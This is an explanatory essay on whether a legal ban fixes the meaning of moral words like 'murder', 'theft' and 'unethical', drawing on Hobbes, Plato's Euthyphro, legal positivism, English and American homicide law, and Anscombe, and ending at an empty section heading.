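# Does a Legal Ban Define What a Moral Word Means?

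## What would it mean for a rule to define a moral word?

Statutes and court judgments use words such as "murder", "theft", "fraud" and "cruelty", and people use the same words to condemn each other's conduct in ordinary life. This usually causes no trouble, because nearly everyone condemns most of what the criminal law forbids under those names. It causes trouble when people's moral judgements differ from the law, or when someone appeals to the law to end an argument about ethics. What a legal ban can settle in such an argument depends partly on ethics and partly on what words mean and what laws are.

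People often treat the law as settling whether a moral word applies. A friend calls some killing murder, and someone answers, "It can't be murder, it was legal." A company plans to try a new drug on volunteers, and a critic objects, "Testing it on people now is unethical, the regulations forbid it." The first speaker infers that "murder" doesn't apply because the law allows the killing, and the critic infers that "unethical" does apply because a rule forbids the test. Both inferences would be valid if the moral word simply meant that a rule forbids the act.

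The definition thesis is the claim that a rule forbidding an act fixes the meaning of the moral word for it, so that to call the act "murder" or "unethical" is just to say that the rule forbids it. In its general form, the thesis is that even the most abstract words of condemnation are legal words, so that "wrong" means "forbidden by law". In its local form, the thesis is that a word for a particular kind of act takes its meaning from the law on that act, so that "murder" covers exactly what the law of murder covers.

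Someone can hold the local form without the general one. They would treat "murder" roughly as most people treat "misdemeanour", and could say without contradiction that a certain murder was the right thing to do. Holding the general form alone is harder. If "wrong" means "forbidden", and "murder" means something like "wrongful killing", then the law defines "murder" too. The remark about the killing depends only on the local form. Because "unethical" names no particular kind of act, the remark about the drug test depends on the general form, which is a far more ambitious claim.

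### Four things a ban can do

People who sound as if they hold the definition thesis often have something else in mind. A ban could do any of four things:

- It could fix the meaning of a word, as the definition thesis has it.
- It could bring a kind of act into existence. Nobody could evade tax before there was tax law. Philosophers call a rule of this sort a constitutive rule, meaning a rule without which the act could not exist. Marriage law is another case. It commands nobody to marry, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* points out, but without it there would be no such thing as bigamy.
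- It could give people a new reason not to act. Driving on the left is harmless in itself. In a country where the law puts everyone else on the right, it is a good way to kill somebody.
- It could serve as evidence that the act is wrong. When a food-safety agency bans an additive, a shopper who knows no chemistry has grounds to think the additive harmful. It was just as harmful the day before the ban.

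One way to tell these apart is to imagine that the legislature repeals the ban and nothing else changes. If the ban fixed the meaning of the word, the word no longer applies, even though the act and its victims are the same. If the ban was constitutive, nobody can do the act any more, just as nobody can evade a tax that has been abolished. If it only gave people a reason not to do the act, they can still do it, and the reason fades as others stop relying on the rule. If it was evidence that the act was wrong, the act is as bad as before.

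A new reason not to do something is easy to confuse with evidence of an existing reason, because both leave a person thinking "I had better not". The philosopher David Enoch's *Reason-Giving and the Law* (2011) distinguishes several ways that law can give people reasons for action. These include "purely epistemic" reason-giving, in which someone points out a reason that was already there, and "triggering" reason-giving, in which a change in the facts brings a standing reason into play. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates triggering with a price rise, which gives a shopper reason to buy less of a product only because the shopper already had reason to limit spending. The traffic law works the same way. Drivers already had reason not to crash into people, and the law changed which side of the road they should drive on to avoid doing so.

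Much of the confusion about bans and ethics comes from shifting between these roles. In the drug test example, the critic may be right that regulators wrote the rule because they had seen early trials go badly, in which case the ban is evidence. Or other companies may be holding back because of the rule, so that any company that goes ahead takes advantage of them, in which case the ban gives a new reason. But evidence sometimes misleads, and stronger reasons sometimes outweigh weaker ones. If "unethical" means "against the regulations", however, no fact about the drug or the volunteers could show that the test was ethical. Treating the ban as a definition therefore turns a decent argument into a conclusive one without adding any support for it.

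Lawyers distinguish between two kinds of offence. A *malum in se* is an act held to be wrong whether or not any law forbids it, such as beating up a stranger. A *malum prohibitum* is an act that is an offence, and wrong if at all, only because a law forbids it, such as parking on the wrong side of the street. This distinction is awkward for the general form of the definition thesis. If "wrong" meant "forbidden", a *malum in se* would be an act that the law forbids whether or not any law forbids it, which is nonsense. Yet judges still reason with the distinction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories* notes, and their reasoning seems to make sense.

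### Words and what they apply to

A word's extension is the set of things it applies to. Two expressions can have the same extension but differ in meaning. For example, "George Washington" and "the first President of the United States" pick out the same man, but someone could understand both and still wonder whether they refer to the same man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), a definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones, and adequate in sense only if it also gives the word the right sense. On the usual view, "Water is H2O" has no possible counterexamples, but it still fails to give the sense of "water", which people understood before there was any chemistry.

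The definition thesis is a claim about sense, the most demanding grade. The usual evidence for it, that the law of murder and the everyday word "murder" cover nearly the same killings, is a fact about extension. We would expect the same overlap if legislators mostly forbade the killings that people already condemned. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, reports that John Austin, the nineteenth-century English jurist, blamed the "frequent coincidence" of law and morality for the tendency to confuse what the law is with what it ought to be.

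Legislatures can define words however they like. A stipulative definition assigns a word a meaning for a stated purpose, as in "for the purposes of this Act", and the new meaning need not match the old one. In 1969 the California legislature added invertebrates and amphibians to the definition of "fish" in the state's Fish and Game Code. Officials supported the change because it would let them regulate the harvest of creatures such as starfish, sea urchins and sponges. Decades later, almond growers and other farm groups sued when the state's wildlife commission wanted to consider four species of bumble bee for its endangered list. In *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022), the California Court of Appeal ruled against them. The court granted that people commonly take "fish" to mean something aquatic, but held that the legislature had used the word as a term of art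 with a broader meaning.

This ruling classified bees as fish for legal purposes, but nobody learned from it that bees are fish. A descriptive definition tries to capture what people already mean by a word, and it fails if it doesn't fit their usage. A stipulation assigns a meaning, so it can't fail in that way, but for the same reason it isn't evidence of what the word meant before. The definition thesis is a descriptive claim about words already in use, so a statute that begins "murder means" is no evidence for it. A defender could reply that the comparison is unfair, because there are biological facts about fish but there may be no facts about murder for a statute to get wrong. That reply has some force, but it rests on a large claim about morality that studying statutes can't establish.

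It helps to distinguish a word's legal sense, which is its meaning as a legal category in a given jurisdiction, from its moral sense, which is its meaning when people use it to judge conduct, including the conduct of legislators. For example, a court can find a driver "at fault" for a collision that no sensible person would blame the driver for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on positivism describes how the two senses come to differ. Suppose a court decides that money is not a "just remedy" for a certain kind of loss. If later courts follow the precedent, the decision helps to fix what "just" means for that purpose, even if people think the decision is unjust. After enough decisions of this kind, legal "murder" may require no intention to kill, and an "equitable" remedy may be plainly unfair.

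Law also borrows moral words. The United States Constitution prohibits "cruel and unusual punishment", so a judge applying the clause has to work out, among other things, what is cruel. If "cruel" just meant "what the law forbids as cruel", the clause would require judges to forbid whatever they forbid. It can guide them only because "cruel" had a meaning before the clause was written.

"Cruel" is what philosophers call a thick word, one that both describes and seems to evaluate. A thin word, such as "bad", evaluates with little description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "selfish" as a thick word, explaining that a bad act is selfish only if the person put their own interests ahead of other people's to some degree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* includes "murder", because calling a killing murder apparently both states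 a fact about it and condemns it. Philosophers disagree about whether the condemnation is part of such a word's meaning or only something speakers usually convey by using it.

The definition thesis is most plausible for thick words, because they have a descriptive part that a statute might supply. The British philosopher Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that a plain description can be enough to make a thick word apply. On her account, anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must, to be consistent, accept that it is rude. A defender of the local form might argue similarly that if the law of murder forbids a killing, the killing is murder and therefore bad.

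The standard reply uses a word whose values many people reject, such as "lewd". The parallel argument would be that an act is an overt sexual display, so it is lewd, and therefore bad. Many people can accept the description and see nothing bad in the act without contradicting themselves. At most, they have to agree that the act is lewd in some neutral sense. Similarly, someone who learns that a killing falls under the statute has to agree, at most, that it is murder in the legal sense. Foot answered that a dried plum is still a prune even if someone refuses to call it one. That is true, but calling something a prune doesn't condemn it. If a killing counts as murder simply because it falls under the statute, it is hard to see why calling it murder would condemn it.

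### Positivists and natural lawyers

Neither of the two main schools of legal philosophy holds that illegal means wrong. Legal positivism is the view that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what a parliament enacted or a court decided, and not on whether the law is good. Austin wrote, "The existence of law is one thing; its merit or demerit is another." Critics have accused positivists of teaching obedience to whatever the state commands. Hart, the leading English positivist of the twentieth century, found nearly the opposite in Austin and the philosopher and reformer Jeremy Bentham, who separated law from morals so that people could recognize a bad law as bad. Bentham advised citizens "to obey punctually; to censure freely", and he thought that some laws might be evil enough to raise the question of resistance.

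Bentham identified two errors in thinking about law. An anarchist reasons that a rule ought not to be law, so it isn't, and anyone may ignore it. A reactionary reasons that because the rule is law, it is as it ought to be and there is nothing to criticise. The general form of the definition thesis repeats the reactionary's error as a claim about language. Later positivists have avoided this error. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz even denied that there is a presumptive duty to obey the law, including in a just state.

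Natural law theorists hold that an account of law has to explain when and why law gives people good reasons to act, and so cannot leave morality out. Their best-known slogan is that an unjust law is not a law. This does not support the definition thesis. If only just rules count as law, then whatever the law forbids really is wrong, but a person has to find out whether a rule is just before knowing that it is law in the full sense, so the ban cannot settle whether the act is wrong. The slogan is also milder than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on natural law compares it to "a disloyal friend is not a friend", and treats it as equivalent to Hart's verdict that some laws are law but too iniquitous to obey.

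Natural law theorists hold that a valid rule can create a new moral obligation, which gives way if the rule is seriously unjust. Immanuel Kant went further and allowed no right to resist even unjust laws. Both views are about people's reasons and duties to obey the law, not about what "wrong" means.

### Wrong because condemned, or condemned because wrong?

The oldest version of the question concerns gods instead of legislators. In Plato's *Euthyphro* (Project Gutenberg's text), Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father for murder. A labourer on the family farm had killed a servant in a drunken quarrel. The father tied the labourer up, threw him in a ditch and sent to Athens to ask a diviner what to do, but the labourer died of cold and hunger before the answer came. The family insists that this was not murder, and that the dead man was a murderer anyway. Euthyphro is sure that piety requires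 the prosecution, so Socrates asks him what piety is.

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro defines the pious as what the gods love. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel, so the same act could be both pious and impious, and the two amend the definition to what *all* the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro says they love it because it is pious. That answer undermines his definition, because if "pious" meant "loved by all the gods", it would mean only that the gods love the pious because they love it. Socrates concludes that being loved by all the gods may be true of everything pious but doesn't explain what piety is.

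Much the same argument applies to legislators. "They made it a crime because it was wrong" is an ordinary explanation of why a country has a law against murder. On the general form of the definition thesis, it means only "they made it a crime because they made it a crime". By contrast, it is natural to say that driving on the left is wrong in a country because the law there condemns it. So whether an act is wrong because it is banned can vary from one ban to the next, and a definition of "wrong" could not allow that.

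Still, Socrates wins partly because Euthyphro gives up the crucial point in a single line. A tougher opponent would have said that the act is holy because the gods love it, and accepted the consequences. Some moral theories take a similar view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on positivism mentions the views that moral norms are valid only if God commanded them, or only if a society's customs contain them. The definition thesis gives a legislature the role that those views give to God or custom. Its defender has to say that before there was law, there was nothing wrong for legislators to notice. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, made the most famous argument for that position.

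## Why would anyone think that law settles what counts as murder or theft?

England was falling into civil war in 1642, when Hobbes, in *De Cive*, argued that only the state can settle which acts are theft or murder. He did not think these acts were innocent until a ruler objected to them. The laws of nature, by which he meant the rules that reason discovers for keeping the peace, forbid theft, murder and adultery everywhere. But they leave open which takings are thefts and which killings are murders. A murder, he wrote, is not just any killing, "but onely that which the civill Law forbids". This is the local form of the definition thesis, and his argument for it is still hard to beat. It goes roughly like this:

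1. Everyone agrees that theft is wrong.
2. People disagree about which acts to call theft.
3. No private person's judgement about that outranks anyone else's.
4. The only other judgement available is the state's.
5. So the state decides what counts as theft, and it announces its decisions as laws.

As Hobbes noticed in a later chapter of *De Cive*, the agreement in the first step is trivial, because people use the name "theft" for takings they think badly of. Gardeners likewise agree that weeds are bad but disagree about whether clover is a weed. The disagreement in the second step comes largely from self-interest. People call whatever they want "good", resent their rivals' success, and find fault with what they resent. Two farmers who both claim a field can each sincerely accuse the other of stealing from it.

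The third step relies on human equality. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes joked that the best sign of an equal distribution of wisdom is that everyone is content with their own share. He also had little faith in experts. Sir Edward Coke, the most eminent English judge of the period, had described law as a perfection of reason that lawyers reach through long study. Hobbes answered in another chapter, "Of Civil Laws", that long study can just as easily entrench a mistake, and that people who have studied equally hard still disagree.

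The argument also needs the premise, missing from the numbered steps, that somebody has to decide. Hobbes thought the alternative was war. Without a common power, there is "no mine and thine distinct", and people own only what they can get and hold. Nobody is a fit judge in their own case, so people in a dispute who will not submit to an arbitrator are, according to the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, as far from peace as ever.

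### Sparta's licensed thieves

Hobbes applied the argument to ancient Sparta, where the law let boys take certain goods from other people as long as nobody caught them. He said that Sparta was not permitting theft, because the law had made the goods the boys' own.

The idea that law settles what counts as theft is more plausible than it sounds. Anyone holding a fish can eat it, but Hobbes pointed out that owning it also means everyone else must keep their hands off, and that takes a rule. The rules can be quite arbitrary. Under England's Theft Act 1968, someone who picks wild mushrooms on another person's land does not steal them unless they pick them for sale or some other commercial purpose. Nobody could work that out by thinking about the nature of theft. Later in the seventeenth century, John Locke held that people can own what they have worked to gather before there is any government,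 and if he was right, theft does not depend entirely on law. But much modern property, such as shares and copyrights, plainly depends on law.

Hobbes may have misdescribed Sparta. According to Plutarch, the Spartans whipped a boy caught taking food, for being a careless thief. The simpler account is that the food still belonged to whoever the boy took it from, and that the city chose not to punish boys who took it undetected. A law could instead transfer ownership only to people who take things undetected, but that would be strange. One way to decide between these accounts would be to find out whether the victim could take the food back the next morning.

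Even if Hobbes was right about Sparta, his example doesn't show that law fixes the meaning of "theft". He says that the boys were not thieves *because the goods were theirs*, and this explanation works only if "theft" already means something like taking what belongs to someone else. If it meant "taking that the law forbids", the law's permission would have been enough to clear the boys, and Hobbes would have had no reason to mention ownership. The law changed who owned the food, and therefore which takings were thefts. Moving house similarly changes who your neighbours are without changing what "neighbour" means.

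Property law does not settle that taking is wrong, either. A land registry can establish that a field is Ann's, but not why Ben should not take her turnips. Most people would explain that by the work Ann put in, or by how badly everyone would fare if nobody could count on keeping a crop. Hobbes answered that subjects promised to obey the laws before they knew what the laws would be, and that reason requires people to keep their promises. So even on his view, theft is wrong because of a rule about promising that no legislature enacted.

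Murder is not much like theft, although Hobbes moves from one to the other with the words "In like manner". No institution has to exist before one person can kill another. A law can also change who owns something, so that taking it wrongs nobody, but murder doesn't depend on anything like ownership that a law could change so that the same killing wrongs nobody.

Plutarch, citing Aristotle, reports that Sparta's magistrates formally declared war every year on the helots, the serfs who farmed Spartan land, so that killing them would not be impious. By Hobbes's reasoning, the declaration meant that killing helots was not murder, just as the law on stealing meant that taking the goods was not theft. But in his account, the law on stealing at least changed who owned the goods. The declaration of war changed nothing about the helots, who had as much reason to want to live as they had the day before.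 If killing them was not murder, that can only be because the magistrates had the power to decide that the word did not apply.

Hobbes would say that without government a killing violates nothing, because people in a state of war may do whatever they judge necessary to survive. This is a claim about what life without government is like and what it permits, so someone who rejects it and thinks that a traveller in a lawless region can be a murderer has not misunderstood the word "murder". The claim also covers only killings that the killer sincerely thinks necessary, which excludes cutting a sleeping stranger's throat for amusement.

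### How far Hobbes went

Some of what Hobbes wrote sounds like the general form of the definition thesis. In *De Cive* he says that a fault, strictly speaking, is whatever a person does, says or wills contrary to the laws. But he also thought that rulers can do wrong. In his view the law does not bind the ruler who makes it, so this would make no sense if "wrong" just meant "illegal". In his chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, he writes that sovereigns "may commit iniquity, but not injustice", where injustice is breaking a covenant and iniquity is breaking the laws of nature.

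Elsewhere in *Leviathan*, Hobbes applies this to a killing. The biblical King David arranged for his soldier Uriah to die in battle and then married Uriah's widow. Hobbes held that David did no injury to Uriah, because Uriah, as a subject, had authorized whatever his king did. But he also held that the killing was contrary to equity and an injury to God. Most people would think that Uriah had grounds for complaint too, but Hobbes is still condemning a killing that no civil law forbade.

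Hobbes also allowed that judges make mistakes. He described a man who flees a capital charge because he fears corrupt judges. The man is later tried and proves his innocence, and the court acquits him but confiscates his goods anyway. Hobbes called this a "manifest condemnation of the innocent" and denied that any number of precedents could make it a correct reading of natural law. He held that a judge who has got a question of equity wrong must decide the next such case differently, because "No man's error becomes his own law".

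This weakens the argument he is famous for. That argument relies on the plausible premise that somebody must have the last word. But a final decision can still be mistaken, as a referee's sometimes is. If a judge can be wrong about equity, then the judge's ruling does not define what equity requires.

In Hobbes's theory, some words of condemnation hardly depend on the state. He defines cruelty as hurting someone without regard to any future good, and pride as refusing to acknowledge others as one's equals by nature. The laws of nature forbid such things, and according to *De Cive* what they forbid "can never be lawful". So Hobbes, the best-known defender of the local form, applied it to "theft", "murder" and "adultery" but apparently not to "cruelty".

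Scholars disagree about how much these limits matter. Jean Hampton read Hobbes as a positivist, for whom whatever the sovereign commands is law, however unjust it seems. S. A. Lloyd called Hobbes's theory "self-effacing", meaning that natural law is supreme but mainly directs people to treat the sovereign's judgement as final, and so to behave as if positivism were true. *On Thomas Hobbes's Fallible Natural Law Theory* (Cuffaro, 2011) argues that both readings give natural law too small a role. Because natural law is unwritten, judges have to work it out afresh in each case, and no ruler can legislate it away. Cuffaro concludes that abuses will be short-lived because rulers will eventually see that iniquity is bad for them, which seems optimistic. Mark Murphy's *Hobbes (and Austin, and Aquinas) on Law as Command of the Sovereign* (2013) places Hobbes closer still to the natural law tradition,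 alongside the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Scholars also disagree about what kind of thing Hobbes's laws of nature are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* lists prudent advice, divine commands and moral imperatives of some other sort as possibilities.

The most useful reading of Hobbes on moral words comes from an old paper, A. E. Taylor's *The Ethical Doctrine of Hobbes*. Taylor argued that natural law already makes adultery wrong, and the sovereign only decides which unions count as adulterous. This fits Hobbes's text well but exposes an awkwardness in his theory. If natural law forbids murder, and the ruler decides which killings are murders, the ruler can always comply by redefining the word. Any real limit on killing has to come from the rules about equity and cruelty, which the ruler can't define.

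### Acts that could not exist without law

A more recent argument for the local form does not rely on Hobbes's view of human nature. It starts from constitutive rules, such as the rules of baseball that make stealing a base possible. The American philosopher John Rawls discussed this example in *Two Concepts of Rules*, and John Searle later gave constitutive rules their best-known formula, "X counts as Y in context C". In *Constitutive Rules*, Searle distinguishes brute facts, which could hold without any institutions, from institutional facts, which could not. If a woman has a ten-pound note in her pocket, it is a brute fact that she has a piece of printed paper there and an institutional fact that she has ten pounds.

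Tax evasion, bigamy and smuggling are institutional in this way. A defender of the local form could say that murder is too, because although killing is a brute fact, certain killings *count as* murder in England, just as certain pieces of paper count as money there.

But the formula fits almost any rule. Joseph Raz argued that the distinction is between kinds of description of an act, not kinds of rule. Even an ordinary rule like a speed limit fits the formula, because people can drive at eighty miles an hour without a speed limit, but they can't be *speeding*. The law may well create the description "murder under English law", but it creates "speeding" in the same sense, and nobody concludes that it creates fast driving or the danger of it. Imagining a law's repeal is a better way to find out what the law has created.

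Law can create an offence, as it did with salt smuggling in France. Under the old monarchy, Brittany was exempt from the salt tax while neighbouring Maine paid heavily, so a peasant who carried a sack of salt from Brittany into Maine was a smuggler. After the National Assembly abolished the tax in 1790, carrying the same sack across the same boundary was an ordinary delivery, and there was nothing left in it to object to.

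Even before 1790, calling the peasant a smuggler did not settle whether he was doing wrong. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) distinguishes between justifying a practice and justifying a particular action that falls under it. The peasant's defenders could have attacked the salt tax as a whole, or accepted the tax and argued that a family with no money could break it. His accusers could have agreed with them about every legal fact and still condemned him. "Smuggling" fits the local form about as well as any word does, which is why it does not condemn much by itself. Repealing the law against murder, by contrast, would leave the victims' families with the same complaint.

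### Leaving the boundary to the courts

Another argument comes from the philosophy of language. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell the two trees apart and he was willing to rely on their judgment. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

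Tyler Burge extended the idea in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). He imagined a man who has had arthritis for years and comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis affects only the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Burge took this to show that the man had been thinking about arthritis all along and had a false belief about it, rather than using the word in a private sense that included ailments of the thigh.

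Something similar can happen with "murder". Someone who thinks murder requires a plan to kill may learn from a lawyer that in England intending serious injury is enough, and say, "So it was murder after all." People follow a trial to find out whether a killing was murder or manslaughter. If they leave the boundary of the word to the courts, as they leave that of "arthritis" to doctors, then law helps to fix what they mean. This may be the best argument for the local form, because it rests on something speakers do.

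People defer to the law about murder and theft for more than one reason. Often they defer to a court about the facts, because the jury heard the witnesses and they did not. That is a reason to trust the verdict, but it has nothing to do with what the word means. At other times they are asking a legal question, such as what sentence the killer faces, so they want the legal sense of the word. In both cases they can still judge for themselves whether the law draws its line in the right place. A mother who hears that the law excuses her son's killer can sensibly call the law unjust, whereas it would be odd for a patient to call the medical definition of arthritis unjust.

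The comparison with trees has a further problem. Botanists are authorities on elms because they know about them, and they can still be wrong about a particular tree. If courts are authorities on murder in the same way, they can be wrong about a particular killing, and the definition thesis is false. If courts are never wrong, because whatever they decide is murder is murder, then they have a power to assign legal categories, and people can recognize that power without letting courts decide what their moral words mean. It is also unclear which courts speakers are supposed to defer to. Botanists in Paris and London agree about elms, but French and English courts may define murder differently, and someone in London who reads about a killing in Paris does not usually look up French law before calling it murder.

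### From tax evasion to torture

Some words depend on law for their meaning more than others. The table starts with words for acts that law entirely creates and ends with words for acts that it only regulates.

| Word | What the law contributes | What would be left without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax evasion | The tax | Keeping one's money |
| Smuggling | The duty, or the ban on the goods | Carrying things from one place to another |
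| Bigamy | Legal marriage, and the limit of one spouse | Two households, and perhaps a deceived partner |
| Theft | Most of the rules about who owns what | Taking things that other people made, use or need |
| Adultery | Who counts as married | Breaking a promise to be faithful |
| Fraud | Duties to disclose, and rules for hard cases | Lying to people to get their money |
| Murder | Degrees, defences and the line with manslaughter | Killing people |
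| Torture | Penalties, and a definition for the courts to apply | Deliberately causing people agony |

The local form is true or nearly true of the first three words in the table. For theft, the law settles many of the facts that the word depends on. For the words at the bottom, the law mostly decides what to do about acts that people could recognize and condemn without it. Murder belongs near the bottom because killing needs no institution, but many dictionaries define it as *unlawful* killing, which would move it much higher.

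## Does "murder" mean unlawful killing?

Dictionaries that define murder as unlawful killing take the phrase from lawyers. No English statute defines murder, and the courts still start from a formula that Coke wrote in the seventeenth century. According to Coke, a person of sound memory and the age of discretion commits murder by unlawfully killing, with malice aforethought, "any reasonable creature in rerum natura under the king's peace", if the victim dies within a year and a day.

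The *Homicide* guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, restates the formula in modern words. The killer must be sane. A "reasonable creature" is any human being, and *in rerum natura* means born alive and breathing through its own lungs. The king's peace excludes killing in wartime. Parliament abolished the time limit in 1996. "Malice aforethought" is the misleading part, because it requires neither malice nor forethought. In England it means an intention to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm, so a man who smothers his dying wife out of pity, on a sudden impulse, acts with malice aforethought.

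American federal law keeps the old words but gives them a different meaning. Section 1111 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines murder as "the unlawful killing of a human being with malice aforethought". Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *16.1 Murder—First Degree (18 U.S.C. § 1111)*, malice also covers killing someone recklessly, with extreme disregard for human life. A man who shoots into a crowded bar to frighten the customers, and kills one of them, can therefore be guilty of murder on federal land but only of manslaughter in England.

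Even in law, "murder" means more than unlawful killing. The next section of the same code defines manslaughter as unlawful killing *without* malice. Someone who kills a friend by playing carelessly with a gun has killed unlawfully and faces up to eight years in prison, while first-degree murder carries death or life imprisonment. So a dictionary would also have to mention the killer's state of mind.

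### A law against what the law forbids

A deeper problem is that if murder is unlawful killing, a law against murder forbids people to kill in ways that the law forbids. A legislature that passed only this law would forbid nothing, just as a sign reading "No illegal parking" doesn't tell drivers where they can park.

Lawyers avoid this circularity by treating "unlawfully" as shorthand for rules set out elsewhere. The CPS explains it as "not self-defence or other justified killing". The Chief Coroner, who advises coroners in England and Wales on when to record an unlawful killing, also excludes accidents and the defence of another person. According to the CPS's *Self-Defence and the Prevention of Crime*, the rules on defending people come from the common law, while those on defending property and making arrests come from two Acts of Parliament. The Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide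 law* (2025), part of a current review of the English law, has a separate chapter on defences.

Written out in full, the law of murder forbids killing a human being with a certain state of mind, subject to a list of justifications and excuses. Self-defence clears the killer completely. Loss of control, diminished responsibility and a suicide pact reduce murder to manslaughter. This definition does not use the word "unlawful", so it is not circular. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, also leaves the word out of its definition of criminal homicide and puts the justifications in a separate article.

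But whoever drew up the list of defences couldn't do it by looking up which killings were murder. Legislatures also revise such lists, as many did when they stopped exempting husbands from the law of rape. Someone who thinks English law should excuse mercy killing, or should stop making allowances for people who lose control, is judging the list by some other standard. That standard could be a moral idea of murder or just a general view about which killings are wrong.

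### Is murder wrong by definition?

The simplest account of the moral sense is that "murder" means wrongful killing. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore asked whether it would be bad if everyone took up murder and the human race died out. He concluded that nobody could prove it would be, because nobody had refuted the pessimists who think that human life is on the whole an evil. In *What Is Wrong with Killing People?*, Ewin (1972) replied that Moore had made a logical mistake. Ewin argued that murder is wrong "because that is what the word 'murder' means", so Moore should have asked about killing instead.

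Ewin roughly defined murder as an intentional killing to which none of the usual defeating conditions, such as self-defence or war, applies. This resembles the legal definition, but no legislature decides which conditions count. Ewin noted that societies have accepted very different ones, including that the victim was a slave or was over sixty-five. He thought that if murder is a moral concept, the conditions can't be arbitrary and people can argue about them. He also denied that proving an act illegal proves it immoral, although he took much of his explanation of why killing is wrong from Hobbes.

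The best evidence for the wrongful-killing account is how people use the word in arguments. Pacifists call all killing in war murder, while people who think soldiers may kill enemy soldiers deny that it is. Likewise, whether people think executions are justified usually predicts whether they call them murder.

People also cite a passage from Aristotle in support, but it doesn't show that badness is part of what words like "murder" mean. In Book II, chapter 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that virtue lies in a mean between too much and too little, but that some acts have no mean. Adultery, theft and murder have names that "already imply badness", so there is no such thing as committing adultery with the right woman at the right time. Hobbes later left the same three words for the state to define. The Greek word translated as "murder", *androphonia*, literally means man-killing. A name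 can imply badness because everything it applies to is bad, just as "arsenic" implies danger although a chemist can define arsenic without mentioning poison.

### Anscombe and Mr Truman

In 1956 Oxford University decided to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who as US president had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who taught there, opposed the degree because she considered Truman a mass murderer. Her pamphlet, *Mr. Truman's Degree* (1956), relies on one principle: "Choosing to kill the innocent as a means to your ends is always murder."

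Anscombe did not think this principle depended on any law. She contrasted it with the Queensberry Rules of boxing, which a fighter can reasonably drop once the opponent has dropped them. The ban on killing civilians and prisoners applies whether or not anyone has written it down or agreed to it.

Anscombe also granted that the bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives, since the Allies would otherwise have invaded Japan to force an unconditional surrender. If "murder" means wrongful killing, granting this was reckless. Truman's defenders could reply that the bombing was justified and therefore wasn't murder, and that would end the argument. But Anscombe held that the bombing was murder whatever good it did. The remaining question was whether anyone may commit murder for the sake of a good result, and she thought nobody may.

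In *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, Stuchlik (2024) reconstructs Anscombe's theory from her published essays and from unpublished papers at the University of Pennsylvania. He calls the claim that "murder" means impermissible killing the "semantic thesis". Anscombe called it a "thought-stopping device" and objected that it makes the commandment against murder useless. "Thou shalt do no murder" would tell people only to avoid killing when they ought not to kill. Nobody could refuse to kill someone *because* it would be murder, since they would first have to establish that the killing was wrong.

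A defender could answer that a rule with little content can still be useful. "Pay your debts" doesn't tell anyone what they owe, but people still need to hear it. However, someone who refuses an order by saying "that would be murder" seems to be giving a reason, while on the wrongful-killing account they are only reporting a conclusion. Anscombe also thought that Moore, whose ethics she rejected, had been right to ask whether murder is ever right, and people do seem to understand that question. But "it was murder, and quite right too" sounds odd to many English speakers, and psychologists' experiments on words of this kind bear on how much that oddity proves.

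### Illegal and unlawful

Anscombe returned to the subject in a lecture in Warsaw, *Prolegomenon to a pursuit of the definition of murder* (1979), which she subtitled "the illegal and the unlawful". The difference between these terms is not obvious in English, and according to a note to the Polish translation, *W poszukiwaniu definicji morderstwa* (1981), they are extraordinarily hard to translate into Polish.

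As she used the word, an act is illegal if an existing rule forbids it, and people can find out whether it is by looking up the rule. A word for illegal salt-selling, such as "smuggling", need not condemn anybody. So a law against killing can't by itself explain why the word "murder" expresses moral condemnation.

"Unlawful" can mean the same as "illegal", but Anscombe thought it also had another sense, which she explained with an invented legal system. In this system, a new code sets a penalty for "unlawful detention", but no earlier rule or precedent covers who may lock up whom. Someone kept in a cellar by a neighbour takes him to court. According to Anscombe, the complaint means something like "he wronged me by holding me, and it is your business to punish him". It can't mean that the neighbour broke an existing rule about detention, because there isn't one. The court then has to work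 out which detentions are wrongs of this kind. It might decide that an official needs proper authority, or that a parent may keep a small child indoors. It starts from what reasonable people think reasonable, and its decisions gradually become rules that later courts can look up.

This is a second way to avoid the circularity. A first law against "unlawful killing" could make sense before anyone had listed the defences, because judges and citizens could already recognize some killings as wrongs that a court ought to deal with. But this doesn't help the definition thesis, because a killing that is "unlawful" in this sense is already wrong before any rule forbids it.

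Anscombe therefore rejected the view that murder is a purely legal concept. She gave as an example of the mistake the remark that it is no longer murder when an English mother kills her newborn baby. (English law treats some of these killings as a separate offence, infanticide.) She pointed out that people talk intelligibly of legalized murder. For example, a police officer might manoeuvre a personal enemy into a situation where the rules allow the police to shoot, and then shoot him. Someone can call this murder without thinking there is anything wrong with the rules.

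Anscombe still thought that law and government mattered. Tolstoy and Camus had condemned executions as murder, partly because it seemed absurd for the state to do to a criminal what the criminal should not have done to anyone else. She objected that, by that reasoning, a court could not imprison a kidnapper or fine a thief. Whether an act is just can depend on who does it and with what authority.

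### Who has a title to kill?

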